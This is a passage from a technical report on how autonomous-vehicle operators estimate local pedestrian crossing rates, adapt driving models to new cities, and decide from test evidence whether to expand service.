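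$$\hat r = \frac{n\,r_{\text{corner}} + w\,r_{\text{group}}}{n+w} \qquad\qquad w = \frac{r_{\text{group}}(1-r_{\text{group}})}{v} - 1$$

Here *n* is the number of people counted at the corner, *r* is a rate, and *v* is the variance of the true rates across corners in the group. The weight *w* is the number of observations the group average counts as. Each corner's estimate depends mostly on the group average when the corners have similar rates, which makes *v* small, and mostly on the corner's own data when the rates differ a lot.

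The Washington blocks can show what a realistic weight looks like. On average, 13.9% of people crossed away from an intersection, and the 20 sites ranged from 3.0% to 36.6%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. That makes *w* about 14, far below the 100 in the home-city prior. With a group average of 14%, the estimates would be:

| Local count | Rate at the corner | Estimate after pooling |
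|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 14% |
| 3 of 6 | 50% | 25% |
| 12 of 60 | 20% | 19% |
| 120 of 600 | 20% | 20% |

Pooling keeps the operator from reading too much into 3 crossings out of 6, and it hardly changes the estimates for corners with good data. The 14% estimate for an uncounted corner calls for caution because, judging by the Washington range, the true rate there could easily be 3% or 35%.

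The method depends on grouping similar sites. In an example from the Federal Highway Administration's guide, seven sites gave an average truck weight of 54,000 lb, give or take 6,900. After the agency added two sites with much heavier trucks, the margin grew to 8,900, so more data made the average less precise. The guide suggests about six sites per group, or more groups with fewer sites in each if money is short. That advice should suit pedestrians too, since a corner with a 10-second walk phase belongs in a different group from one with a 53-second phase.

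An operator can also test whether a corner fits its group. The model here has several levels, with people inside corners and corners inside a group. Evans (2007), in *Comment*, discusses conflict checks for models of this kind. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict Using Prior-to-Posterior Divergences* (Nott, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measures how far the data move the prior, and its method also extends to such models. If one corner conflicts with the rest, the operator should treat it as a separate context and look for the reason.

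### Estimating a rate without labels

Labelling thousands of encounters takes time, so an operator may want a quick estimate from a crossing predictor it already has. Counting the people the predictor flags doesn't work, because false alarms and missed crossers distort the total. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* identifies two dominant ways to correct for these errors.

One uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the predictor is right and wrong for each behaviour. Suppose labelled data from the home city show that the predictor flags 80% of people who cross (its sensitivity) and 10% of people who don't (its false-alarm rate). In the new city it flags 31% of everyone. If *π* is the local crossing rate, then

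$$0.31 = 0.80\,\pi + 0.10\,(1-\pi) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{0.31-0.10}{0.80-0.10} = 30\%$$

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* proves that this estimate approaches the true rate as the data grow, even if the predictor is biased or badly calibrated, under three conditions. The cues that go with each behaviour must be the same in both places, every behaviour in the new place must also appear in the training data, and the predictor must be able to tell the behaviours apart. The paper's error bound grows as the predictor gets weaker. In the formula above, the error grows because the estimate divides by the gap between sensitivity and the false alarm rate, which is smaller for a weaker predictor.

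The other method, from Saerens and colleagues, needs reasonably accurate probabilities but no confusion matrix. The operator takes the training prior as the first estimate of the local base rate, corrects every prediction for that estimate, and averages the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate. The operator repeats this until the estimate stops changing. For the same predictor with a training prior of 50%, the estimates are 50%, 40%, 35%, 33%, 31% and so on, approaching 30%.

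On the artificial data described earlier, with a training prior of 50%, the two methods gave these estimates:

| True rate | Repeated reweighting | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 80% | 77.3% | 73.9% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Reweighting did better at the extremes, but both methods pulled the estimates towards the training prior. The paper also describes a statistical test for whether the rate has changed. In ten runs at each rate, the test detected every change and raised no false alarms when the rate was still 50%.

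Errors of this size would be a serious problem for rare behaviour. If the true rate is 2% and the false-alarm rate in the new city is 11% instead of 10%, the confusion-matrix method gives an estimate of 3.4%. If the false-alarm rate is 8%, the estimate is negative.

A newer method, *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu, 2025), updates the estimate as data arrive, which would suit an operator that wants to monitor a city continuously. Hu finds a trade-off between how quickly the estimate adapts and how accurate it is. The method still assumes that the cues relate to pedestrians in the same way in the new city as in the training data.

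### How the label-free methods fail

Suppose people in the new city often lean into the road to look for the bus, so the predictor flags 20% of those who wait, compared with 10% at home. If it flags 31% of everyone and 80% of crossers, the true crossing rate is 18%. The confusion-matrix method gives 30% because it uses the false-alarm rate from home. Reweighting also gives 30% because it counts each lean as evidence of crossing and uses the result to set the next prior. Since both methods can produce the same wrong estimate, an operator shouldn't treat matching results as confirmation.

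*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) measured this kind of failure by estimating the share of positive product reviews. With training on electronics reviews and testing on book reviews, both 50% positive, reweighting was wrong by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 points when training and testing used the same mix of products. The confusion-matrix method's error rose from 1.8 points to 14.7 under the same change. The paper concludes that there is no general way to tell reliably which type of shift has occurred. A change of cameras could have a similar effect on a driving system. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) gives the example of hospitals whose different equipment makes the same disease look different in the data.

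A modest labelled sample fixes much of this. In the example with the bus, the operator takes 500 encounters at random from the local video and has people label them. The pedestrian crossed in 92 of them (18.4%), but the predictor flagged 156. By comparing the labels with the flags, the operator can see the higher false-alarm rate.

The operator can then combine the labels with the predictions for the rest of the video, using a method called prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which in this case is

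$$\hat\pi = \lambda\,\bar g_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(\bar y_{\text{labelled}} - \lambda\,\bar g_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

where $\bar g$ is the share of people the predictor flags, $\bar y$ is the share who really cross, and *λ* sets how much to rely on the predictor. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even if the predictor is biased. With 10,000 unlabelled encounters and *λ* at 1, it is 0.31 + 0.184 − 0.312, or 18.2%.

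The predictions don't add much precision here because the predictor is weak in this city. The 500 labels alone give a margin of 3.4 percentage points. Setting *λ* to 1 increases the margin to 3.9, while the best value, about 0.40, reduces it to 3.0, which would take 660 labels without the predictions.

A better predictor would save more work. In simulations with 200 labels, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that good predictions roughly halved the length of the interval, while poor ones made it slightly longer. The paper also found that when the same labels trained and corrected the predictor, with no adjustment for the reuse, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 87% of the time.

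*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows how to work out in advance how many labels a study needs. The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, so an operator can't label only the clear daytime clips and apply the correction to the whole city. Rare behaviour needs more labels. If pedestrians cross in 2% of encounters, a random sample of 500 encounters would contain only about 10 crossings.

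### A record for one context

The operator should produce a short record for each context so that anyone can see what it assumed and what it found. Here is an invented example for a truck-stop lot.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | Aisles between parked trucks, 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
| Event | A person enters the area that the cab or trailer will sweep within three seconds |
| Denominator | People within 5 m of that area while the truck is moving |
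| Assumed rate | 2%, from streets in the home city, as Beta(2, 98) |
| Data | 400 encounters over 20 nights, from human-driven trucks and two fixed cameras |
| Measured rate | 34 of 400, or 8.5% |
| 95% interval | 5.7% to 12.5%, allowing for people who walk together |
| Conflict check | Probability of 34 or more under the assumed rate: about 0.003 |
| Not covered | Snow, holiday weekends, nights when the lot lights are out |
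| Decision | Reject the 2%. Keep a human driver in the lot at night until the truck passes tests at rates up to 12.5%. Recount if the layout or lighting changes |

The truck's software should start from the best estimate, 8.5%, because its braking threshold already allows for a miss being worse than a false stop. The operator should use the upper limit, 12.5%, when judging whether the truck is safe enough to work in the lot, since they can't yet rule out a rate that high.

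## Can a model be corrected for a new place without retraining it from scratch?

An operator can often correct a driving model without retraining it from scratch. The simplest correction changes a single number, but it is enough only if the new place differs just in how often people cross. Corrections for larger differences need more local data, and most of them change the model itself, so earlier safety tests no longer cover it.

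| Remedy | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the prior or the braking threshold | The local base rate | Each cue means the same as at home |
| Recalibrate the probabilities | Several hundred labelled local encounters, more if crossing is rare | The model still ranks people in roughly the right order |
| Fine-tune the model | Local driving scenes | Those scenes represent the whole area |
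| Train on pooled cities | Data from several places | The new place resembles a mix of the others |
| Add location as an input | Training data from each location | Location stands in for whatever makes behaviour differ |
| Adapt while driving | Unlabelled sensor data | The model can detect its own errors |
| Generate synthetic local data | A map or unlabelled local video | The people in the synthetic scenes behave like local people |

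### Correcting the output

An operator can reset the prior with the odds correction described earlier, or move the braking threshold, which has the same effect. In the earlier example, the car braked at a 20% chance of crossing, or odds of 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 33.6, the ratio of Strasbourg's prior odds to Nagoya's, gives odds of about 0.0074. So a car with Nagoya's prior would need a threshold of 0.74% to brake for the right people in Strasbourg.

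Correcting the probability is usually safer than moving the threshold, because a planner may also use the probability to choose a path or a speed. Neither method works on an end-to-end model that doesn't output a probability of crossing.

Recalibration uses labelled local encounters to adjust the probabilities. A common version fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

$$\log O_{\text{new}} = a \log O_{\text{old}} + b$$

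If *a* is 1 and *b* is the logarithm of 33.6, this is the same as resetting the prior. Letting *a* vary also corrects a model that is too confident or not confident enough.

Recalibration can help even when a cue means something different in the new place. In the earlier example of people leaning out to look for a bus, the predictor flagged 156 of 500 people, and about 74 of those crossed, so recalibration would put the chance of crossing at 47% for a flagged person. Resetting the prior to the correct local rate would have given 64%, because that calculation still uses the false-alarm rate from home. But if the model gives the same score to people looking for a bus and people about to cross, recalibration can't separate them, and the model has to learn new cues.

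### Fine-tuning on local scenes

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on data from the new place. *To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a planner with a shared core and four sets of add-on weights, each trained for a different area. In three unfamiliar areas of Aichi, Japan, choosing with hindsight the best of the four sets for each scene would have reduced the average error by only 0.9 m. Fine-tuning on 20 scenes from one of the new areas cut the average error from 12.4 m to 6.9 m.

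Without any protection against forgetting, fine-tuning raised the error in the model's driving plans for the four original areas by a combined 17–38 m. Mixing 200 scenes from those areas into the training, a method called replay, reduced the increase to 0.9 m.

The error here is the largest sideways distance from the line of the starting lane over eight seconds, so even a good path around a bend has a large error. The local scenes also contained no other road users. The experiment is evidence that a planner can learn unfamiliar roads from very little data, but it does not show whether the same is true of unfamiliar pedestrians.

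Fine-tuning can also reduce the error in a planner's path but make its driving worse. In a separate test, Li's team fine-tuned a planner on three cities in the nuPlan dataset and tested it in the fourth. For Singapore, the sideways error fell by 35%, but when the planner controlled a simulated car there, its driving score fell from 0.858 to 0.598 and its score for staying on the drivable area fell from 0.97 to 0.76.

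Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, found a similar conflict between measures. They trained a planner called SparseDrive in Boston and tested it on recorded drives in Singapore, where 0.174% of its plans led to a collision. Fine-tuning on the Singapore training data cut this to 0.114%. Fine-tuning on random samples of 5%, 10% and 15% of that data brought the planned paths closer to the human driver's but raised the collision rate to 0.198%, 0.201% and 0.185%.

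The increases are too small to prove that a little local data does harm. The validation set has about 6,000 samples for both cities, so the difference between 0.174% and 0.198% is at most one or two samples. But the results don't support the idea that even a small amount of local data makes a car safer.

The operator's choice of scenes may matter as much as the number. RoCA compares each scene with a library of typical situations and estimates how uncertain its prediction is. When the team picked the most uncertain 5% of scenes and also used RoCA in training, the collision rate was 0.135%. An operator that selects scenes this way still needs a separate random sample to measure the base rate, because the method deliberately picks unusual scenes.

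### Pooled data and location labels

Another option is to train one model on many places. Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of using their virtual-reality recordings from Germany and Japan: a separate model for each country, a pooled model, a pooled model with the country as an extra input, and a pooled model that first sorted the data into clusters of similar cases. The table shows the average results of their neural networks on people who were not in the training data.

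| Training | Accepted gap, average error | Use of the zebra crossing, accuracy | Path predicted before entering the road, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate countries | 1.082 s | 94.1% | 0.79 m |
| Pooled | 1.064 s | 95.2% | 0.75 m |
| Pooled, with a country label | 1.076 s | 94.1% | 0.72 m |
| Pooled, with clusters | 1.055 s | 94.8% | 0.68 m |

Pooling beat separate training on all three tasks, but it nearly doubled the training data, which may explain most of the improvement. It lowered the error for German gaps from 1.132 to 1.080 seconds but raised the error for Japanese gaps from 1.032 to 1.049 seconds.

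The country label made the pooled model slightly worse at predicting gaps and zebra crossing use. It helped the neural network predict paths, where the two groups differed more, but it didn't help a random forest. For gaps, all the differences are under 0.03 seconds, on errors of more than a second, so none of these choices matters much. The label might help more in predicting whether somebody crosses at all, which the experiment didn't measure.

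A label for Germany or Japan doesn't help a model predict how pedestrians will behave in France. Clusters are more promising for a third country because they group people by behaviour or by the traffic they face. An operator could also give the model the measured local crossing rate as an input, provided the training data covered places with a wide range of rates.

Distance on a map is a poor guide to which add-on weights will suit a new place. When Li and colleagues blended the four sets of weights according to how close each training area was, the average error rose from 13.7 to 15.9 m. In a dense urban area, the weights from the nearest training area performed worst of the four.

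### What developers report about new countries

Wayve, a British company that licenses driving software to carmakers, has published the most about entering new countries with a single model trained on data from several countries. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, training on data from the UK, the US and Germany improved performance in every region more than training on local data alone. The magazine also reports that after training on 500 hours of American data, collected over eight weeks, the system performed nearly as well in the US as in Britain.

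EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* says Wayve's system did three times better in Germany without fine-tuning than in its first American deployment. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) says a month of local data in Japan doubled the system's score on the company's own measure. EVMagz reports gains of up to 275% in Japan and 150% in the UK after optimisation.

These figures suggest that local data helps quickly and that experience in one country carries over to another. They don't show how safe the result is, because they are ratios without a published starting point. A doubling in performance, for example, could mean that a car went from one mile between mistakes to two. None of the figures covers pedestrians separately.

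Wayve also uses "zero-shot" more loosely than usual. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, says the company has driven zero-shot, that is, without fine-tuning for each city, in more than 500 cities. Slides by Fabris list Varese and Minato as places with no earlier data, but Seattle and Vancouver as places where partners had supplied some.

### Adapting while driving

Test-time adaptation changes a model's weights during the drive, with no labels. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, changed only the numbers that rescale and shift signals between layers. In SparseDrive, that is 7,680 of 86 million parameters. Each update tries to reduce

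$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[-q_i\log q_i-(1-q_i)\log(1-q_i)\bigr] + \lambda\,\lVert \hat p - p\rVert^2$$

The first term measures uncertainty about what is in the scene. Each $q_i$ is the model's confidence in one detection, and the term is smallest when every $q_i$ is near 0 or 1. The second term compares the car's current position, $p$, with the position $\hat p$ that the planner would have predicted from the previous frame. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 by default.

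The method limits each update by keeping every weight within 0.005 of a running average of its recent values. It then reruns the previous frame with the changed weights and keeps the change only if the predicted position moves closer to the real one. In the tests on recorded drives, it also reset the weights to their original values at the start of each scene. An update took about 18 milliseconds on average for SparseDrive.

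The team trained SparseDrive on Boston data alone and tested it in three districts of Singapore:

| Place | Collision rate before | Collision rate after | Path error before | Path error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.01% | – | 0.61 m | – |
| Holland Village | 0.51% | 0.47% | 1.32 m | 1.25 m |
| One-North | 0.45% | 0.25% | 1.06 m | 0.90 m |
| Queenstown | 0.10% | 0.06% | 1.08 m | 0.98 m |

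Both measures improved in every district, but by very different amounts. Adaptation removed almost half of the extra collisions in One-North and only 8% of them in Holland Village, the worst of the three. Even after adaptation, One-North's rate was 25 times Boston's. That multiple is shaky, because 0.01% of the 6,000 samples in the usual validation set is less than one sample. (Fractions are possible because the rate averages over three time horizons.)

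A bigger problem is that the model's feedback came from human driving in Singapore, where each frame recorded where a person had driven. A driverless car would mostly go where its own planner sent it. If it planned to pass someone at the kerb at full speed and then did so, its prediction would match its motion, even if the pedestrian had to jump back.

Fang and colleagues also tested five models that controlled a simulated car on ten routes with heavy camera noise. With adaptation, the driving score improved for all five models. The collision rate fell for three, in one case from 70% to 40%, and stayed the same for two. These results are encouraging, but ten routes is a small sample, and where the team had several configurations, it reported the one with the best adapted score. The experiment also tested recovery from bad images rather than a move to a new city.

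### How a model can reinforce its own mistakes

Rewarding confidence pushes uncertain estimates further towards whichever answer the model already rates as more likely. If the model gives a dim figure a 40% chance of being a pedestrian, the first part of the formula pushes that estimate towards zero. Fang and colleagues apply this rule to what the car detects rather than to who will cross. If a developer applied it to crossing, the 17.7% estimate for the leaning pedestrian in Strasbourg would also fall, although the true chance is 88%.

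The safeguards help but don't remove the risk. Under severe camera noise, the planner UniAD had a collision rate of 0.95% without adaptation and 0.72% with the full method. The rate was 0.96% without the final check on each update, and 0.99% with every safeguard in place but only the position-matching part of the formula. The final check tests whether an update agrees with past motion, so it can accept one that makes a collision more likely.

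Li and colleagues found a more extreme failure. TENT, an older adaptation method, cut their planner's sideways error to 3.4 m, better than fine-tuning on local scenes, but did so by planning almost the same path in every scene. Another method kept the error low by planning paths that covered only 12 m in eight seconds. An operator who checked only the error score would have judged both methods successful.

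A changed model therefore needs new safety evidence, from its old areas as well as the new one. Resetting a prior is the easiest change to test, because engineers can replay recorded encounters and see which braking decisions differ. After fine-tuning, they can at least freeze the new weights and test them before release. Separate add-on weights for each region, like those in Li's planner, also let an operator withdraw one region's update without changing the others. A fleet that adapts while driving is much harder to approve, since each car may be running weights that nobody has tested.

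### Generating local data

Synthetic data can help prepare a driving model for a new city before launch. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on Singapore data and tested them in Boston. Their generator takes the lane lines and the outlines of vehicles and pedestrians from a Singapore scene and creates new camera images around them. A vision-language model describes unlabelled Boston video, and these descriptions guide the buildings, plants and light in the new images. Since every object stays where it was, the original labels still apply.

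| UniAD's training | Collision rate in Boston | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore only | 0.442% | 1.045 m |
| Singapore, with ordinary image enhancement | 0.353% | 1.034 m |
| Singapore, with CityGen | 0.350% | 0.984 m |
| Real data from both cities | 0.373% | 0.871 m |

CityGen reduced collisions by about a fifth, but ordinary image enhancement did almost as well. The planner also collided less often with CityGen than with real Boston data, and its collision rate was lower still (0.333%) with only half the Singapore data. That pattern looks more like noise in a rare event than a real advantage. The detection results are better evidence. The accuracy score rose from 10.2 to 13.1, compared with 16.5 for a model trained on both cities.

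CityGen addresses a covariate shift but can't correct a pedestrian base rate, because the people in its Boston-style images stand where they stood in Singapore. To correct the base rate as well, an operator would have to use local counts to change how often people cross in the generated scenes.

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, simulate local traffic instead. They put copies of a Boston-trained model on a map of Singapore and train them together, with a reward for reaching a goal and penalties for colliding, leaving the road or drifting too far from human driving. The share of nine-second drives that reached their goal rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%.

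Most of the gain came from keeping the car on the road. Off-road failures fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and collision failures fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. All the simulated agents were vehicles, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map doesn't capture local driving culture. The same method could include pedestrians, but someone would have to set how often they cross, and a wrong rate would give the car a wrong prior.

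### Relying less on the prior

A planner can also allow for what a pedestrian could do, however unlikely it is. Suppose a person stands *w* metres from the car's path and could move towards it at speed *u*. Using the earlier symbols for the braking delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the car can always either stop or get past first if its speed is no more than

$$v = 2a\left(\frac{w}{u} - t\right)$$

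With the delay and braking assumed earlier for a car, the limits are:

| Distance from the car's path | Limit if the person walks at 3.5 feet per second | Limit if the person hurries at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 14 mph | The car can't pass safely |
| 1.5 m | 28 mph | 8 mph |
| 2 m | 43 mph | 16 mph |
| 3 m | 72 mph | 31 mph |

The true limits are lower, since the formula ignores the car's length and a person can walk into the car's side. The formula doesn't require an estimate of how many people cross, so it applies equally in Nagoya and Strasbourg. It does require a top speed for pedestrians, and a child can run faster than 2 m/s. But the limits of human movement vary much less between cities than crossing rates do.

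The same formula applies to people the car can't see. If a child could run out at 2 m/s from behind a parked SUV 1.5 m from the car's path, the limit is again 8 mph, about half the speed of the Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica. At that speed, a 200 m street lined with parked cars would take 57 seconds instead of 18 seconds at 25 mph. Beside a busy pavement, a car that allowed for every possible pedestrian movement might hardly move. A practical system would apply the strictest limits only at a few places and times, and would use pedestrian base rates to choose them.

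### Prediction sets

A prediction set lists possible outcomes, such as "waits" and "crosses", and is guaranteed to contain the real one at least, say, 95% of the time. The usual method, conformal prediction, works with any model. It scores each of *n* past encounters by how badly the model predicted it, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The score in position (*n* + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, becomes the limit. For a new encounter, the set includes every outcome whose score is within the limit. The guarantee still holds if the model is poor, but the sets are larger and less useful.

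The guarantee assumes that the new encounter comes from the same mix as the past ones, and it holds only on average across encounters. If 5% of people cross, sets that contain only "waits" are right 95% of the time and meet the guarantee, even though they are wrong for every person who crosses. In a city where 30% cross, the same sets would be right only 70% of the time.

Setting a separate limit for people who cross solves this under prior shift, because the limit covers 95% of them however many there are. A 95% limit requires at least 19 recorded crossers, and a 99% limit requires at least 99. At a base rate of 2%, recording that many takes about 950 encounters for the 95% limit and 5,000 for the 99% limit. If the cues have changed, the operator has to collect those encounters in the new city.

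Li and colleagues checked whether a limit set in familiar areas still held in new ones, but the planner's errors in the two sets of areas differed too much for the guarantee to apply. With a tolerance of 5 m, their method did not choose a path in any scene, which is a reasonable response to uncertainty but would make a car block the road in traffic.

A valid set can still make a car slow down unnecessarily. Suppose that covering 95% of crossers means including "crosses" in the set for 40% of the people who wait. Downtown, where the car in the earlier example encounters 10 people a mile, it would slow down unnecessarily almost four times a mile. A better predictor would reduce that number. Lowering the coverage would also reduce it, but the set would then leave out "crosses" for more of the people who do cross.

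## What evidence should permit expansion, and what should stop it?

Operators still have to test whether a corrected model drives safely in the new place, and they usually do this in stages. Each stage, or gate, exposes the public to a little more risk than the one before. Operators should decide in advance which results would stop the expansion, because after a year of preparation they will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

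| Gate | What it can reveal about pedestrians | What should block progress |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the new area with the validated ODD | Contexts that are new, or much more common than at home | A context with no local count, or a crossing rate above any the car has passed tests at |
| Test local scenarios | Whether the car copes with local kinds of crossing | An avoidable collision, or poor results at the upper limit of the local rate |
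| Run the software without control | Whether its probabilities match what people do | A gap in any context that chance can't explain |
| Drive with a safety driver | How people respond to the car's own driving | A takeover that prevented a collision with a pedestrian, until engineers have found and fixed the cause |
| Begin a limited driverless service | What people do when nobody is at the wheel | A near-miss rate above the limit, or an injury that a careful driver would have avoided |
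| Widen the service | Whether the results hold at other hours and on other streets | A new context that hasn't been through the earlier gates |

The first comparison has to cover what can happen and how often. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) defines the place where a system will run by its possible scenarios and the frequency of each. By that definition, the two blocks of H Street in Washington are different places, although both could satisfy the same ODD. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) proposes that operators name the exact routes or area, because parts of the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, apply only to one location. One such part is a review of hazardous stretches of a route.

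The cheapest direct test of a prior is shadow mode, in which a person drives while the software makes predictions that have no effect on the car. Suppose the software predicts an average crossing probability of 2% over 2,000 encounters at one type of corner. If that estimate is right, about 40 people should step out. If 70 do, the operator should stop and correct the model, because a gap that large would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of occurring if the estimate were right and people acted independently. Shadow mode can't show how pedestrians would have responded to the software's driving. If the human driver slows down and a pedestrian then crosses, nobody knows whether that person would have stepped out in front of a car that kept going.

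A safety driver makes it possible to test this, but takeovers are hard to interpret. A cautious driver may take over before the software can react, so engineers need to replay the scene in simulation to see what the software would have done. A falling number of takeovers might mean better software or less attentive drivers. The operator in Tempe, for example, would not have recorded many takeovers because she was looking at her phone. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the trend in takeovers is useful for planning but shouldn't be the basis of a safety claim.

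Waymo's preparations in Denver followed roughly the same order as the table. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) outlines the company's wider process for deciding whether a system is ready. Waymo sets acceptance criteria on measures such as avoiding incidents, completing journeys and obeying driving rules, and uses simulation and road tests to check them before launch. It also assesses whether its own argument and evidence are credible. This process broadly resembles the gates above, but an outsider can't tell from the outline how wrong a pedestrian prediction would have to be to delay a launch.

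California requires manufacturers to test with a safety driver and then without one before they apply for commercial deployment, according to Mishra (2026). Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

### What miles without a crash can prove

If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about $e^{-rn}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, an operator needs enough clean miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

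$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

It takes about 3 million miles without a crash to show that the crash rate is below one per million miles, and about 300 million to show that it is below one per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need 200 days for the first and 55 years for the second. One crash would raise the first requirement from 3 million miles to 4.7 million.

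Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93 crashes that injured a pedestrian over 271.3 million miles, or one every 2.9 million miles. An operator would need to drive about 8.7 million miles in a new city without such a crash to show that it does better than human drivers there. Showing that driverless trucks are safer would take far more driving, 2.8 billion miles without a pedestrian death, because there is only roughly one such death per 940 million freeway miles.

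Regulators ask for far less than this. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer of ordinary cars to drive 25,000 test miles throughout the intended ODD before changing the operating conditions on an existing permit. Driving 25,000 miles without a crash shows only that the crash rate is below about one per 8,300 miles. The test can catch a car that regularly misjudges people, but it can't show whether the car injures pedestrians more or less often than human drivers do.

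Counting crossings instead of miles gets more evidence from the same driving. In the earlier invented example, someone crossed into the car's path once every 1,000 miles in the suburb and once every 2 miles downtown. A downtown test of 25,000 miles would include 12,500 crossings, the same number as 12.5 million miles in the suburb. The fleet of 100 cars could collect them in two days. But even if the cars handled all 12,500 without a failure, that would only show that they fail less than once in about 4,200 crossings.

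### Filling the gap with near-misses

Near-misses are much more common than injuries, so an operator can estimate their rate within weeks. It might count each time a car and a pedestrian pass the same point less than a second apart. Suppose the home city has one pedestrian injury for every 2,000 near-misses, and the cars have 100 near-misses in their first 100,000 miles in the new city. The estimated injury rate is then one per 2 million miles. A count of 100 has a margin of about 20% either way, whereas 100,000 miles without an injury would only show that the rate is below one per 33,000 miles.

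The estimate assumes that near-misses lead to injuries equally often in both cities, which may be wrong if, for example, the new city has faster roads. If each near-miss there were four times as likely to lead to an injury, the true rate would be one per 500,000 miles. The home ratio is also uncertain because it rests on Waymo's 7 pedestrian injury crashes, and a count that small could be off by a factor of two in either direction by chance alone.

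Hard braking is a poorer guide to safety than near-misses, though it is easier to log. It misses cases where the car barely reacts, as in Tempe, and cases that pedestrians resolve themselves, which in Washington were far more common than hard braking by drivers. It also includes cases where a car with too high a prior for pedestrians brakes for people it would not have hit. A better record would include how close the car and the person came, and which of them gave way.

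Near-miss counts can also stop predicting injuries if the operator rewards its engineers for lowering them. The engineers could reduce hard braking by making the car brake later and more gently, which would lower the count but make the car more dangerous.

### How much of the old city's record should count?

A company that has driven tens of millions of miles at home will want them to count as evidence of safety in the next city. Counting them fully assumes that the car is just as safe there, while ignoring them discards useful evidence. Zhao and colleagues, including the software reliability specialist Lorenzo Strigini, use conservative Bayesian inference to give those miles partial weight.

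An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution for the crash rate, which nobody can justify in detail. The conservative method needs only a few statements, such as "we are 90% sure that the car meets its design target". Its result is the least favourable one given by any prior that fits those statements.

In one example, the aim is to show with 95% confidence that a car has no more than 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, the 2013 rate for American drivers. The standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the requirement rises to 476 million.

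The company then takes the car to a second city after 69 million clean miles in the first. The number of extra miles depends on how sure the assessor is that the second city is no more dangerous for the car:

| Confidence that the new city is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

Even 1% doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement. At 80% confidence, the second city needs more than twice as many miles as the first did, partly because the assessor's 90% confidence in the design applied only to the first city. By the paper's formula, a company with no home miles would need about 194 million miles in the second city, so the 69 million miles driven at home reduce the requirement by only about 20 million.

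The saving is small because a clean home record, though good evidence that the car isn't dangerous everywhere, is weak evidence against the possibility that it is safe at home and dangerous in the new city. Only driving in the new city can test that. In the 80% case, a very long home record even raises the requirement, because it suggests that the car is exceptionally safe at home, and under the least favourable prior the new city is worse exactly when that is true.

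Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply a similar method to one city in two seasons. In their numerical example, adverse conditions make up 14% of scenarios in autumn and winter and 9% in spring and summer. This difference supports 90% confidence that the warmer months are no worse. Even in this favourable case, with the same streets and an easier season, 1,000 clean scenarios from the colder months replace only about 120 from the warmer ones.

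When an operator moves between cities, local pedestrian counts are a sensible basis for the assessor's confidence that the new city is no worse than the old one. An operator moving from Nagoya to Strasbourg could hardly claim 80% confidence, because many more people cross on red in Strasbourg. An operator moving the other way would have a better case. In Zhao's example, if this confidence falls to 10% or less, the method gives no support to the safety claim, however many miles the company has driven. An operator may also be able to make the claim for some places, such as wide streets with long walk phases, but not for others, such as the streets around a stadium.

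The same line of research offers a way to plan a staged launch. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this method, which Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". They tie each stage to a conservative estimate of the chance that the cars will run without failure for a limited period ahead. A simpler calculation shows why the length of that period matters. If every crash rate was equally plausible at the start, a fleet that has driven a million miles without a crash has a 91% chance of driving another 100,000 without one, but only a 50% chance of driving another million. The operator can justify a small expansion now and use the results to justify the next one.

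### What the rules require

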